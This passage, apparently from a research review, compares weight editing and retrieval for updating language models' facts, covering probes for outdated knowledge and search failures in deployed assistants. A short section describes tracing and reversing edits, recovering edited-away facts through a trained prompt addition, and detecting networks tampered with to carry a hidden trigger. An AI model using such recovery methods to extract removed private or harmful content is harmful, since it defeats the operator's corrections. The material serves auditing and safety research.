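Ren and colleagues also tested edited versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, on five sets of mathematics problems. The model averaged 53.5% before editing, 50.7% after 10 ROME edits and zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, it averaged 53.9% after 10 edits and 53.1% after 100, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by about four points. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the model gave the new answer to only 46% of edited questions and correctly answered 8% of questions that depended on the edited facts, so preserving its reasoning did not ensure that it used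 the corrections.

When the researchers combined editing with retrieval by adding SCR's search to an edited model, the result depended on how much damage the edits had done. After 100 ROME edits, the model answered no question correctly even with the search. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, it answered 85% of the edited questions correctly, about the same as the original model with SCR, but only 30% of the dependent ones, compared with the original's 46%.

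Retrieval can also change answers unrelated to a correction, even though it leaves the model's weights alone. In a stricter check of unrelated questions, SCR left 46% of answers identical word for word after the whole sequence, compared with 1% for AlphaEdit and 100% for GRACE. Many of the differences under SCR were probably harmless changes of wording, since it lost few right answers in the earlier study.

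### Time per correction and time per answer

Editing costs time once per fact, and retrieval costs time with every question. Ren and colleagues measured 14.07 seconds for an AlphaEdit edit and 0.83 seconds for an answer from the edited model. SCR took almost no time to add a fact, but 1.75 seconds to answer with 1,000 facts in its store. An edited model therefore saves 0.92 seconds per answer, and the break-even point is

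14.07 / 0.92 ≈ 15 questions per corrected fact

Editing 1,000 facts would take almost four hours, and the time saved in answering would make up for that after about 15,300 questions on any subject. A popular assistant could receive that many in minutes. Lower accuracy is a stronger objection to weight editing than the time it takes.

Increasing the store from 100 to 1,000 facts added less than a tenth of a second per answer and no noticeable memory use. Thede and colleagues also found that retrieval at most doubled the answering time after half a million updates. Chronos is more accurate but prompts the model several times for one question, which takes more computation that accuracy scores don't reflect. LoRA adds no search at answer time, but the WikiBigEdit version needed ten passes through each batch of new facts.

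### How fair the comparisons are

The retrieval systems had unusually clean stores. These always contained the necessary facts, except for the questions about the past in the Liu, Cao and Li benchmark. In WikiBigEdit and the SCR tests, the stores held only the updates, without the outdated documents that can mislead a model. The editing methods benefited too, because they received an exact list of correct facts. But a company's document collection is much messier, and retrieval would probably score lower there.

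In one experiment by Ren and colleagues, retrieval also received better information than editing. The experiment tested descriptions of whole events, such as the founding of a company and the appointment of its chief executive. SCR used the original text, while the editing methods used separate subject–relation–object facts that GPT-4o had extracted from it. On Llama 3.1 8B, SCR answered 53% of the questions about these events correctly, and AlphaEdit answered 14%. Some of that gap may come from details lost in the extraction.

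The comparisons used weak forms of further training. Both LoRA tests taught a model short facts through small additions to its weights, with a rank of 4 or 8. Neither used background stories and multi-step questions, which worked well for Gao and colleagues, or continued pretraining on large amounts of newer text. The editing methods were also older than EvoEdit and EngramEdit. The results therefore justify more doubt about ROME, MEMIT and simple fine-tuning than about changing the weights in general.

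Both SCR studies relied mainly on invented facts, which are a poor guide to how a reasoning model handles real corrections. WikiBigEdit and the Liu, Cao and Li benchmark use real facts, and retrieval also performed best on the updated ones, which makes the overall ranking more believable.

Differences in scoring can shift the figures by about ten points. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 8B and the same ZsRE questions, He and colleagues report 77% reliability, while Ren and colleagues report 69%. On rephrased questions, they report 65% and 56% respectively. He and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the expected text within its first 30 tokens, while Ren and colleagues relied on the judging model. The editing settings may also have differed.

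All the edited and trained models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Liu, Cao and Li also tested retrieval on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both several generations old by late 2026. With repeated searches, these models correctly answered 92–93% of questions about one date and 56–60% of questions about several dates, well above Llama 3.1 8B's scores. Current models should be better at planning searches and combining the results, but it is unknown whether their weights are also easier to edit.

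### The case for changing the weights

An edited or retrained model answers without a search, which matters most when speed is important or the prompt has little room. It also works without a connection, for example on a phone or in a secure facility. Retrieval can work offline too if the device stores the documents. A few thousand corrections take up little space, but the device still has to search them and process a longer prompt.

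The best argument for changing a model's weights concerns facts that a task requires but nobody asks about. If a user wants a seating plan for a dinner of payments-industry executives, a model with the change in its weights might include Lores as the head of PayPal without being asked who runs the company. A retrieval system first has to detect that it should look up each name. Similarly, a programming assistant may call a discontinued function because nothing in the request suggests checking it. In WikiBigEdit, retrieval found both facts only 10% of the time, which shows how easily a search can miss something that the question does not name.

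None of the four studies tested offline use or tasks of this kind. The closest evidence comes from the questions that required several facts, on which the simple forms of editing and training did no better than retrieval. Gao and colleagues' training method is more promising, but their questions still led the model toward the new fact, which a request for a seating plan would not do.

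## What measurements inside models reveal about outdated facts

Retrieval helps only when a system looks a fact up, so an internal signal marking outdated facts would be valuable. Small models do have such a signal, but it is probably closer to a forecast that a fact will change than to knowledge that it has. Measurements of edited weights give firmer evidence that most edits leave the old fact in the model, where someone with access to the weights can often recover it.

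### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns a model's internal state at a given layer, h, into a single score:

score = w·h + b

To train a probe for outdated facts, a researcher runs the model on many questions, labels each by whether the fact has changed since the training cutoff, and saves the model's hidden state h as it begins its answer. An algorithm then chooses the weights w and the constant b so that changed facts score high and unchanged ones score low. The researcher has to test the probe on facts it wasn't trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights could memorize the training examples.

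The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two changed facts score 3 and 1, and two unchanged facts score 2 and −1, the changed fact scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

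A high AUROC shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to alter that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues trained their drift probe on six models with two to nine billion parameters. They wrote 3,511 questions, each naming a year from 2010 to 2026, about 1,342 facts from Wikidata. The facts cover only four relations: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners.

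The current version of the paper, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reports an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 for the probe and 0.49 to 0.56 for methods that measure the model's confidence or the likely correctness of its answer. In the first version, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, and the other methods averaged 0.49 to 0.57. The more detailed figures below come from the first version.

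A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is still correct, because models often give outdated answers with high confidence. About 31% of outdated answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

A fact can have changed after a model's cutoff only if the question concerns a later year, so the probe could have done well just by detecting the year in the prompt. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested it again using only questions about years after each model's cutoff.

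| Model | Training cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 |

This control doesn't entirely remove the influence of the year in the question. Among questions about years after a 2022 cutoff, those about 2026 are still more likely to concern a changed fact than those about 2023. The scores are consistent with this influence, since Llama 2 has the most years after its cutoff and the highest score. But the models with 2024 cutoffs also had far fewer changed facts to learn from, which could explain the same pattern.

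### How can a model register a change it never saw?

Llama 2's main training text ended in September 2022, so its weights can't record who took office in 2025. Something other than a record of the changes must therefore distinguish the changed facts from the unchanged ones.

The model's training data may have included some of the changes. *LLMLagBench* found that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, and newspapers report some changes before they happen. This could account for changes close to the cutoff, but probably not for those that came years later.

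Another possibility is that the probe detects how often facts of that type change. As an invented example, suppose half the questions concern coaches, who stay 1.5 years on average, and half concern owners, who stay 15. If departures are equally likely at any time, the chance of a change within t years is 1 − exp(−t/T), where T is the average tenure. Three years after the cutoff, that chance is 86% for coaches and 18% for owners. A rule that flagged every coach and no owner would have an AUROC of 0.84 based on turnover alone, without any information about a particular person.

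Models represent, at least roughly, whether a fact can change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to separate changeable facts, such as a player's team, from unchangeable ones. The probes were 74–89% accurate on relations absent from their training set, compared with 60–64% for a classifier that saw only the wording of the question. The fame of the subjects didn't explain the result either. All four relations in the drift study are changeable, though, so the drift probe would need a finer measure of turnover than the distinction between changeable and unchangeable facts.

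The probe might also detect how recent the stored value is. A prime minister who took office a month before the training cutoff is more likely to still be in office two years later than one who was near the end of a final term.

In their best control, Elbadry and colleagues compared pairs of models on identical prompts about facts that had changed between the two models' training cutoffs. Only the newer model's training period covered the change. They scored each prompt with each model's own probe. Across twelve pairs, the probability that the older model had the higher score ranged from 0.975 to 0.998.

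That result rules out a probe that relies only on the subject, the relation, the subject's fame or turnover, because these were the same for both models. It doesn't rule out a probe that combines turnover with elapsed time. The newer model may have stored a more recent holder, and the year in the question is closer to its cutoff, or even before it. A forecast based on each model's latest information would therefore produce the same pattern.

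Another control compares stale recalls with anachronisms, where the model also names a former holder but the fact has not changed since training. In all six models, the probe's average score was positive for stale recalls and negative for anachronisms, so the score depends on more than whether the model names a former holder.

The models' answers add to the doubt about what the first probe detects. Most wrong answers about changed facts matched nobody on the list of holders (864 of 1,219 from Llama 2 and 226 of 263 from Qwen2.5). A model that invents a name probably has no outdated value to flag, but these questions still count as changed facts. A separate probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. That result is less puzzling, because whether a model is recalling or inventing a name doesn't depend on events after its training.

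The drift probe is most likely reading a forecast based on the type of fact, the year in the question and perhaps the age of the stored value. A fairly simple way to test this would be to give those three inputs to an ordinary statistical model and check whether the probe does any better. The paper's first version includes no such baseline.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Elbadry and colleagues argue that drift has its own direction in the model's internal space, nearly at right angles to correctness and uncertainty, and that methods based on those two inherently cannot detect it. The cosines between the probes' weights were at most 0.136, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. When the researchers calculated the directions from simple averages instead, some cosines reached 0.60.

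They also tried to alter the signal. They computed a direction, the difference between the model's average state for stale recalls and its average state for correct answers, and removed it from the model. This changed none of 300 answers in Llama 2 and 4–9% of answers in three other models. Adding a large amount of the same direction made outdated answers less likely, but in three of five models it also made correct answers less likely. It seems to reduce the likelihood of whatever answer the model was about to give. Both experiments used this direction instead of the probe's own w, so neither directly tests whether the model uses what the probe reads.

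### Triggering a search

Even if the model doesn't use a signal, other software can read it and start a search when the score is high. Elbadry and colleagues report that this method achieved comparable accuracy with less retrieval, though the first version of their paper gives no figures.

Suppose a threshold catches 80% of changed facts and wrongly flags 20% of unchanged ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions concern changed facts, the system runs 260 searches instead of 1,000 and misses 20 changed facts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For deciding when to search, a forecast that a fact has changed would work as well as real knowledge of the change, but an operator who already has PayPal's regulatory filing doesn't need either from the model.

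The probe requires access to the model's activations and must be trained separately for each model. Nobody has shown that it works in models as large as those of late 2026, or for other kinds of fact, such as laws and prices.

### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

According to the formula for a ROME edit, the edit disturbs facts whose keys overlap with the edited one. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, use a related idea to estimate the risk before anyone changes the weights. Their method, CLaRE, runs each fact's prompt through the model as far as the last of the middle layers that store facts. It saves the state h at the final fragment of the subject's name and compares two facts by the cosine of their states:

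CLaRE(i, j) = hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

The researchers tested CLaRE on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They edited one fact in each pair with five methods and measured how much the model's output for the other fact changed. The rank correlation between the CLaRE score and this change was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an earlier method that compares the gradients of the two facts. On average, CLaRE's correlation was 62.2% higher.

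CLaRE was also 2.74 times faster and used 2.85 times less memory. It saves even more storage. For Llama 3 8B, a state takes up about 16 kilobytes, compared with about 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. The states for all 11,427 facts in the study's collection would fit in under 200 megabytes.

When two facts had an overlap score below about 0.7, editing one had little effect on the other, but above that score the effect rose steeply. Many of the overlaps would be hard to guess. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. An engineer could use a list of these overlaps to choose questions for a locality test, which would make it much more demanding than a test that asks for the capital of France.

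The correlations may be somewhat too high, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results for the same measure. A high score also doesn't guarantee a large effect. Changing Denmark's capital to London hardly affected the answer for Sweden, despite a score of 0.88. The score also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from those that should follow from a correction, so it can't show whether the correction has propagated properly.

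### Finding and undoing edits

An outside inspector may want to know whether someone has edited a model and what the edit changed. Earlier detectors could only check facts from a list. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used internal states and output probabilities to classify each fact as edited or original. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) used the ten highest output probabilities to detect facts supplied through the prompt, which requires no access to the weights.

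Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, needed neither a list of facts nor the original weights. To find the new answer, they made hundreds of edits of their own and trained the rest of the model to name the answer when given an edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. To restore the old answer, they split the edited matrix W into simple components, ordered by size:

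W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A ROME edit has to be strong to override the old fact, so it tends to show up in the largest components of the edited matrix. Deleting the few largest components removes most of the edit and leaves most of the matrix intact. The table shows how often each procedure worked on single edits, counting an answer as restored if its first token matched the original model's.

| Editing method | Model | New answer identified | Old answer restored | Components deleted per matrix |
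|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 10 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% | 33 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% | 2,162 |

AlphaEdit's changes are much harder to trace because they don't stand out in the largest components. Undoing one edit in Llama 3 meant deleting more than half of the matrix's 4,096 components. That could easily damage other knowledge, so restoring saved weights is safer.

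Edits also seem to share a mechanism. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask, a list of weight positions to set to zero, on 3,000 ROME or MEMIT edits. On edits it had not been trained on, the mask made three models prefer the old answer in 68–82% of cases, while removing 4.5–15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits write an unusually strong signal, which draws the attention of later layers away from the old fact without erasing it. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, but gave the edited ones 0.87 after ROME. If the model can still retrieve the old fact in other ways, it is less surprising that it still uses that fact to answer questions that depend on the edited one.

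The old fact can be recovered without changing the model's weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a reusable addition to the model's input that recovered the old answer for 80.07% of edited facts it had not been trained on, across three models and five editing methods. An operator who edits a model to remove a harmful or private statement therefore can't assume that the statement is gone. After an ordinary correction, an unusual prompt could still make the model name the former chief executive as the current one.

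*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that a third party could use the same traces to verify that an update contains only the corrections its developer has declared. An inspector who has both the old and new weights can subtract one from the other, and a single ROME edit appears as a rank-one change in one matrix. Ordinary further training leaves a difference that is much harder to interpret. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models that read the raw weights of small networks could often pick out the one someone had tampered with through extra training, but none found the phrase that triggered its hidden behavior.

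## How deployed assistants handle changed facts

Assistants that search the web usually give the current answer to a simple question about a changed fact, and they do far better than the same models without search. The remaining errors occur when an assistant doesn't search, reads only the extracts in the search results, or finds the right page but relies on a worse one. Journalists, fact checkers and consumer groups have seen such errors in public products, though their reports rarely show how common the errors are or what caused them.

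### Deciding to search

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) measured how often four models search when they need to. The current version of the paper dates the experiments to August 2026. The 288 questions were about facts like who currently heads a company, and every answer had changed after the models' training cutoffs. The instructions didn't mention searching, and the models could search at most twice.

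| Model | Questions on which it searched | Right answers | Right answers when software always searched first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

Every answer the models gave without searching was wrong. These answers account for about 40% of GPT-5 mini's errors, but only 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

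For the last column, software ran a Google search for each question, had the model summarize the titles and extracts of the first two results, and gave it that summary to answer from. This simple setup beat the built-in search by about 20 percentage points or more. Unlike the built-in search, it searched for every question, and it also used a different search engine and differently worded queries, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most. An operator who needs current answers could still copy the setup without knowing this.

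Searching can also introduce errors. On a second set of questions about older facts, GPT-5 mini's searches corrected 246 of 363 wrong answers but made 26 of 244 right answers wrong. The model also became overconfident when it searched, so a confident tone after a search is weak evidence that the answer is current. When Kale asked for a confidence score with each answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10 without search to 0.27 with it.

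### What models know about their own cutoffs

A model that misjudges where its knowledge ends has a poor basis for deciding when to search. *LLMLagBench* asked models without search 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, and told them to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. Another model scored the answers, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped.

| Model | Cutoff its developer states | Cutoff the model gives | Drops found by testing | Refusals after the last drop |
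|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 | 46% |

GPT-4o would be easy to manage because all three dates agree and the model nearly always declines to answer questions about later events. The model gpt-oss-120b is much harder because it places its cutoff two years too early, yet attempts most questions about events after its training data ends.

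Separate training phases may explain some of these drops, but the one in February 2023 probably has another cause, because it is the first drop for twelve models from nine developers. The questions may get harder at that point, or public collections of web text may have changed. The same drop in Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic trained that model.

A newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) list the knowledge cutoffs in developers' documentation in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same cutoff as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, January 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 has a cutoff of May 2025, and GPT-5.4 has one of 31 August 2025. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of its three GPT-5.6 models.

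### Answering from the list of results

*Retrieved but Not Read* tracks 225 changed facts from search to answer in Luna, a deployed assistant. The facts include 62 revisions to US drug labels, 52 financial facts, 47 sports transfers and 43 deaths. Each change took effect after 16 February 2026, and none had been announced before that month.

Without search, Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly. With OpenAI's own search tool, it correctly answered 188 (93.5%) of the 201 questions it didn't decline. The 13 errors may include values that were never correct as well as outdated ones. With so few answers, the true error rate for questions like these could be from about 4% to 11%.

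Unlike Kale's models, Luna searched in each of its 1,747 trials. But in 53.6% of them it opened no page and answered from the snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows under each result.

In one failure, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna ran one search, which included Chriss's name and was restricted to PayPal's website. It opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on the site. Enrique Lores had by then held the job for five months. Including Chriss's name in the search probably contributed to the error, since it favors pages from his time in charge. Missing training text may not fully explain the error, because Chriss left two weeks before Luna's stated cutoff.

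To compare models on equal terms, the researchers gave every model the same ten saved search results for each of 223 facts. Each set included a page with the right answer, which the researchers had to insert in 62 cases. In the table, a contradicted citation links to a page that conflicts with the answer it is meant to support.

| Model | Right answers to open questions | Searches with no page opened | Answers with a contradicted citation |
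|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

Luna opened pages far more often here than with its own search, but was no more accurate. How much a model reads evidently depends on the search tool as well as the model. OpenAI's tool returned 23 results per search, which may often have contained enough information to answer the question.

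Across all seven configurations, 6.4% of answers based only on search snippets were outdated (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened (8 of 632). Some of that gap may reflect differences in the models and subjects in each group. For example, Qwen3 8B relies on snippets most and is also the weakest model. Sports questions are especially risky because 72% of the result lists showed a player's new club in a snippet and 70% showed the old one. Among the open models, 20.2% of sports answers based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 2.1% of those that cited an opened page.

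An experiment on 50 claims about athletes comes closer to showing cause. Each claim named the athlete's former club, and the table shows how many times a model accepted it.

| Model | No search results | Ten search results | Athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

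All three models did better with the page in the prompt than with a list of search results. This supports the idea that failing to read the page causes errors, although providing only one page also removes the other, possibly outdated results. Search made Qwen3 8B much worse at this task. Without search, the model accepted almost none of the false claims, and the search results seem to have led it to accept more.

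Outdated facts were also easy to miss when they weren't the subject of the question. When asked for sources for a short list of facts about a person, one of them outdated, Luna failed to flag the outdated line in 10 of 81 cases and gpt-oss-120b in 29 of 44. Repeating the request after each page the model opened fixed 41 of 157 failed checks of this kind, a change that anyone who controls the software can easily make.

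When an answer to an open question was outdated, the page it linked to usually contradicted it (27 of 33 citations, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers). A user who follows the link will therefore often discover the mistake. Checking the link wouldn't have helped in the PayPal case, because the cited article was outdated too.

Assistants may do worse in ordinary conversations than in these tests, because most test prompts required them to end with one of a fixed set of verdicts, including "cannot verify". In a check without search, adding this requirement made Luna 17.5 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim.

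### The old and new answers inside the model

Some models repeated the old club even with the current page in front of them. To see how, the researchers used the logit lens, which takes a model's internal state at a middle layer and converts it into scores for the next word, as if the model stopped there. They compared two prompts about the same player. Both listed the former club as a known fact, and one also contained the player's current Wikipedia page. The effect of the page on a club's score is

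Δ = score with the page − score without it

Anthony Gordon, for example, moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. At layer 35 of Qwen3 8B, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered "Barcelona". The next table averages such changes over the upper third of the layers. The scales differ between models, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

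| Model | New club, model updated | New club, model failed | Old club, model updated | Old club, model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +19.03 | +5.67 | −21.19 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.34 | +0.92 | −2.39 | −0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | +9.46 | +3.42 | −7.39 | −2.41 |

Even when the models failed, the page made the new club more likely, but it mostly failed to make the old club less likely. In the upper layers of Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, the new club typically led at first, then the old club overtook it near the end. In Gemma, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

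The old club was also written in the prompt, so this result doesn't show that training outweighed evidence. The experiment is closer to an assistant whose memory notes contradict a web page than to one relying on its weights alone. The researchers also observed the scores without altering them, so they can't say what causes the late reversal. Gemma's averages for failures are based on nine cases.

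### Choosing between conflicting pages

Hu and colleagues studied 144 harder questions, many of which require combining facts from several pages. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with OpenAI's search and 48.6% without search. With Tavily, a weaker outside search service, it got 41.0%, which was worse than with no search.

For each failure, the researchers checked whether the model had retrieved the necessary evidence. They then ran the question again with only the right documents. If the model answered correctly, they put the other retrieved documents back and ran it once more. If it then failed, those other documents had misled it.

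By this method, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures involved a mistake in using the evidence, and 27.8% involved a mistake in finding it. A failure can involve both mistakes. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%.

Kale found nearly the opposite. Its two annotators blamed misuse of good evidence for only 7–16% of failed searches on changed facts, and attributed the rest to badly worded queries or poor sources. Part of the difference is that Kale's questions are easier, since reading a chief executive's name off a page takes little reasoning. The labels also differ. Built-in search tools don't reveal everything a model retrieved, so an annotator who sees an outdated source may blame the source even though a current one was also available. Hu and colleagues would call the same failure distraction. The PayPal case is hard to give a single label because the query, the source and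 the lack of reading may all have contributed.

Hu and colleagues then built fixed sets of documents to find out what misleads models most. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 mini, with roughly the same amount of text in each set of misleading documents.

| Documents supplied | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Only the right ones | 70.8% |
| Right ones and outdated ones | 64.6% |
| Also genuine pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
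| Also false or re-dated pages, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| Same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages did the least damage. A newer page with a different scope, such as a national record where the question asks for the world record, can look like an update. A re-dated page is worse for an assistant that favors recent sources, because its date is fake. Asking the model to judge each document before answering raised accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% in the fourth row. When the only misleading documents were outdated, it lowered accuracy slightly, to 62.5%.

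These results are more about conflicting evidence than about facts that changed after training. Only 21 of the 144 questions concern 2026, and GPT-5.4 could answer almost half of the full set without search. Of the faulty reference answers the researchers found, 76% had become outdated since they were written.

### News answers from public assistants

Public broadcasters tested free consumer assistants in late May and early June 2025. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union [EBU] and BBC, 2025) reports results from 22 EBU members and partner organizations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 30 common questions.

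The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Most of that often-quoted figure has nothing to do with outdated facts. Poor sourcing affected 31% of answers, and significant inaccuracy affected 20%. The EBU's page on the study says the 20% covers both invented and outdated information, and it also includes misquotations. The headline results therefore give no separate rate for outdated answers, although the report calls them one of the most common accuracy problems.

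The examples make the distinction clearer. These answers had once been right:

- ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left.
- Copilot answered a question about Portugal's election with the result from 2024, a month after the election of May 2025.
- Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, on the strength of a BBC article from 2006.

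Updating Perplexity's knowledge would not have prevented two of its errors. It claimed that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it, and it made up quotations for a story about a strike in Birmingham.

The test design may have affected the number of outdated answers. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which could have steered it toward that broadcaster's old articles. The broadcasters also chose some questions about fast-moving stories, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Almost half of the answers to that question had significant problems other than sourcing.

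In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in mid-2025. The two rounds aren't strictly comparable, because the BBC used some paid versions of the assistants in the first and only free versions in the second. The EBU (2025) announced that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026 it was still relying on the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe assistants that are now several generations old.

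In a newer test, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions. It scored timeliness separately from factual accuracy. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Repeating the questions daily can show whether an error persists, which a single screenshot can't.

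### What a single case can show

A confirmed case proves that an error can happen in a product people use. We can't estimate how often it happens from such cases, because people publish the wrong answers and not the thousands of right ones. We also can't identify the cause from the wrong answer alone, as three answers from the broadcasters' test illustrate.

In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was the pope. Francis had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer included the date of his death, so it must have had that information but failed to use it. ChatGPT linked to an irrelevant Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and Gemini recommended searching a broadcaster's website for more about Francis. ChatGPT and Gemini plausibly gave outdated answers from their weights, but only a record of their searches could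 confirm this.

Gemini also denied that a real event had happened. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that they hadn't been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station, from June 2024, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. The BBC lists the free Gemini model at the time as 2.5 Flash. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 would cover months of news about the astronauts, but the June 2024 boundary that *LLMLagBench* measured would cover almost none. The model may therefore have lacked the information or failed to recall it. A search would have settled the matter in either case. A similar answer to the Portuguese broadcaster RTP cited no sources.

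When Which?, a British consumer organization, asked chatbots about money, some answers were outdated and others were invented. ChatGPT sent users looking for lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. When asked for the best savings rates, it recommended a product that had never existed. An up-to-date list of public services would fix the first error, but fixing the second requires checking that the product is real.

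### The duty to correct personal data

European Union law requires some corrections. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected without undue delay. Neither article covers facts that aren't about a person, such as changes to a drug label.

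The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. The first, filed with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block the answer only by also blocking other information about the person.

The second complaint, made to Norway's authority in March 2025, was about a more serious error. ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and had mixed this false claim with correct details about his family and home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but the group argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

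Both complaints concern data that was false from the start, not data that became outdated. A date of birth doesn't change, and the murders never happened. The complaints are allegations by one party, not findings by a regulator. They still show why correcting a model can be harder than correcting a database, where a clerk could change one field.

An outdated statement about a person may still be accurate about the past. Chriss could reasonably ask for a correction if ChatGPT said he still ran PayPal, but blocking every statement that mentions both him and the company would also remove accurate information.

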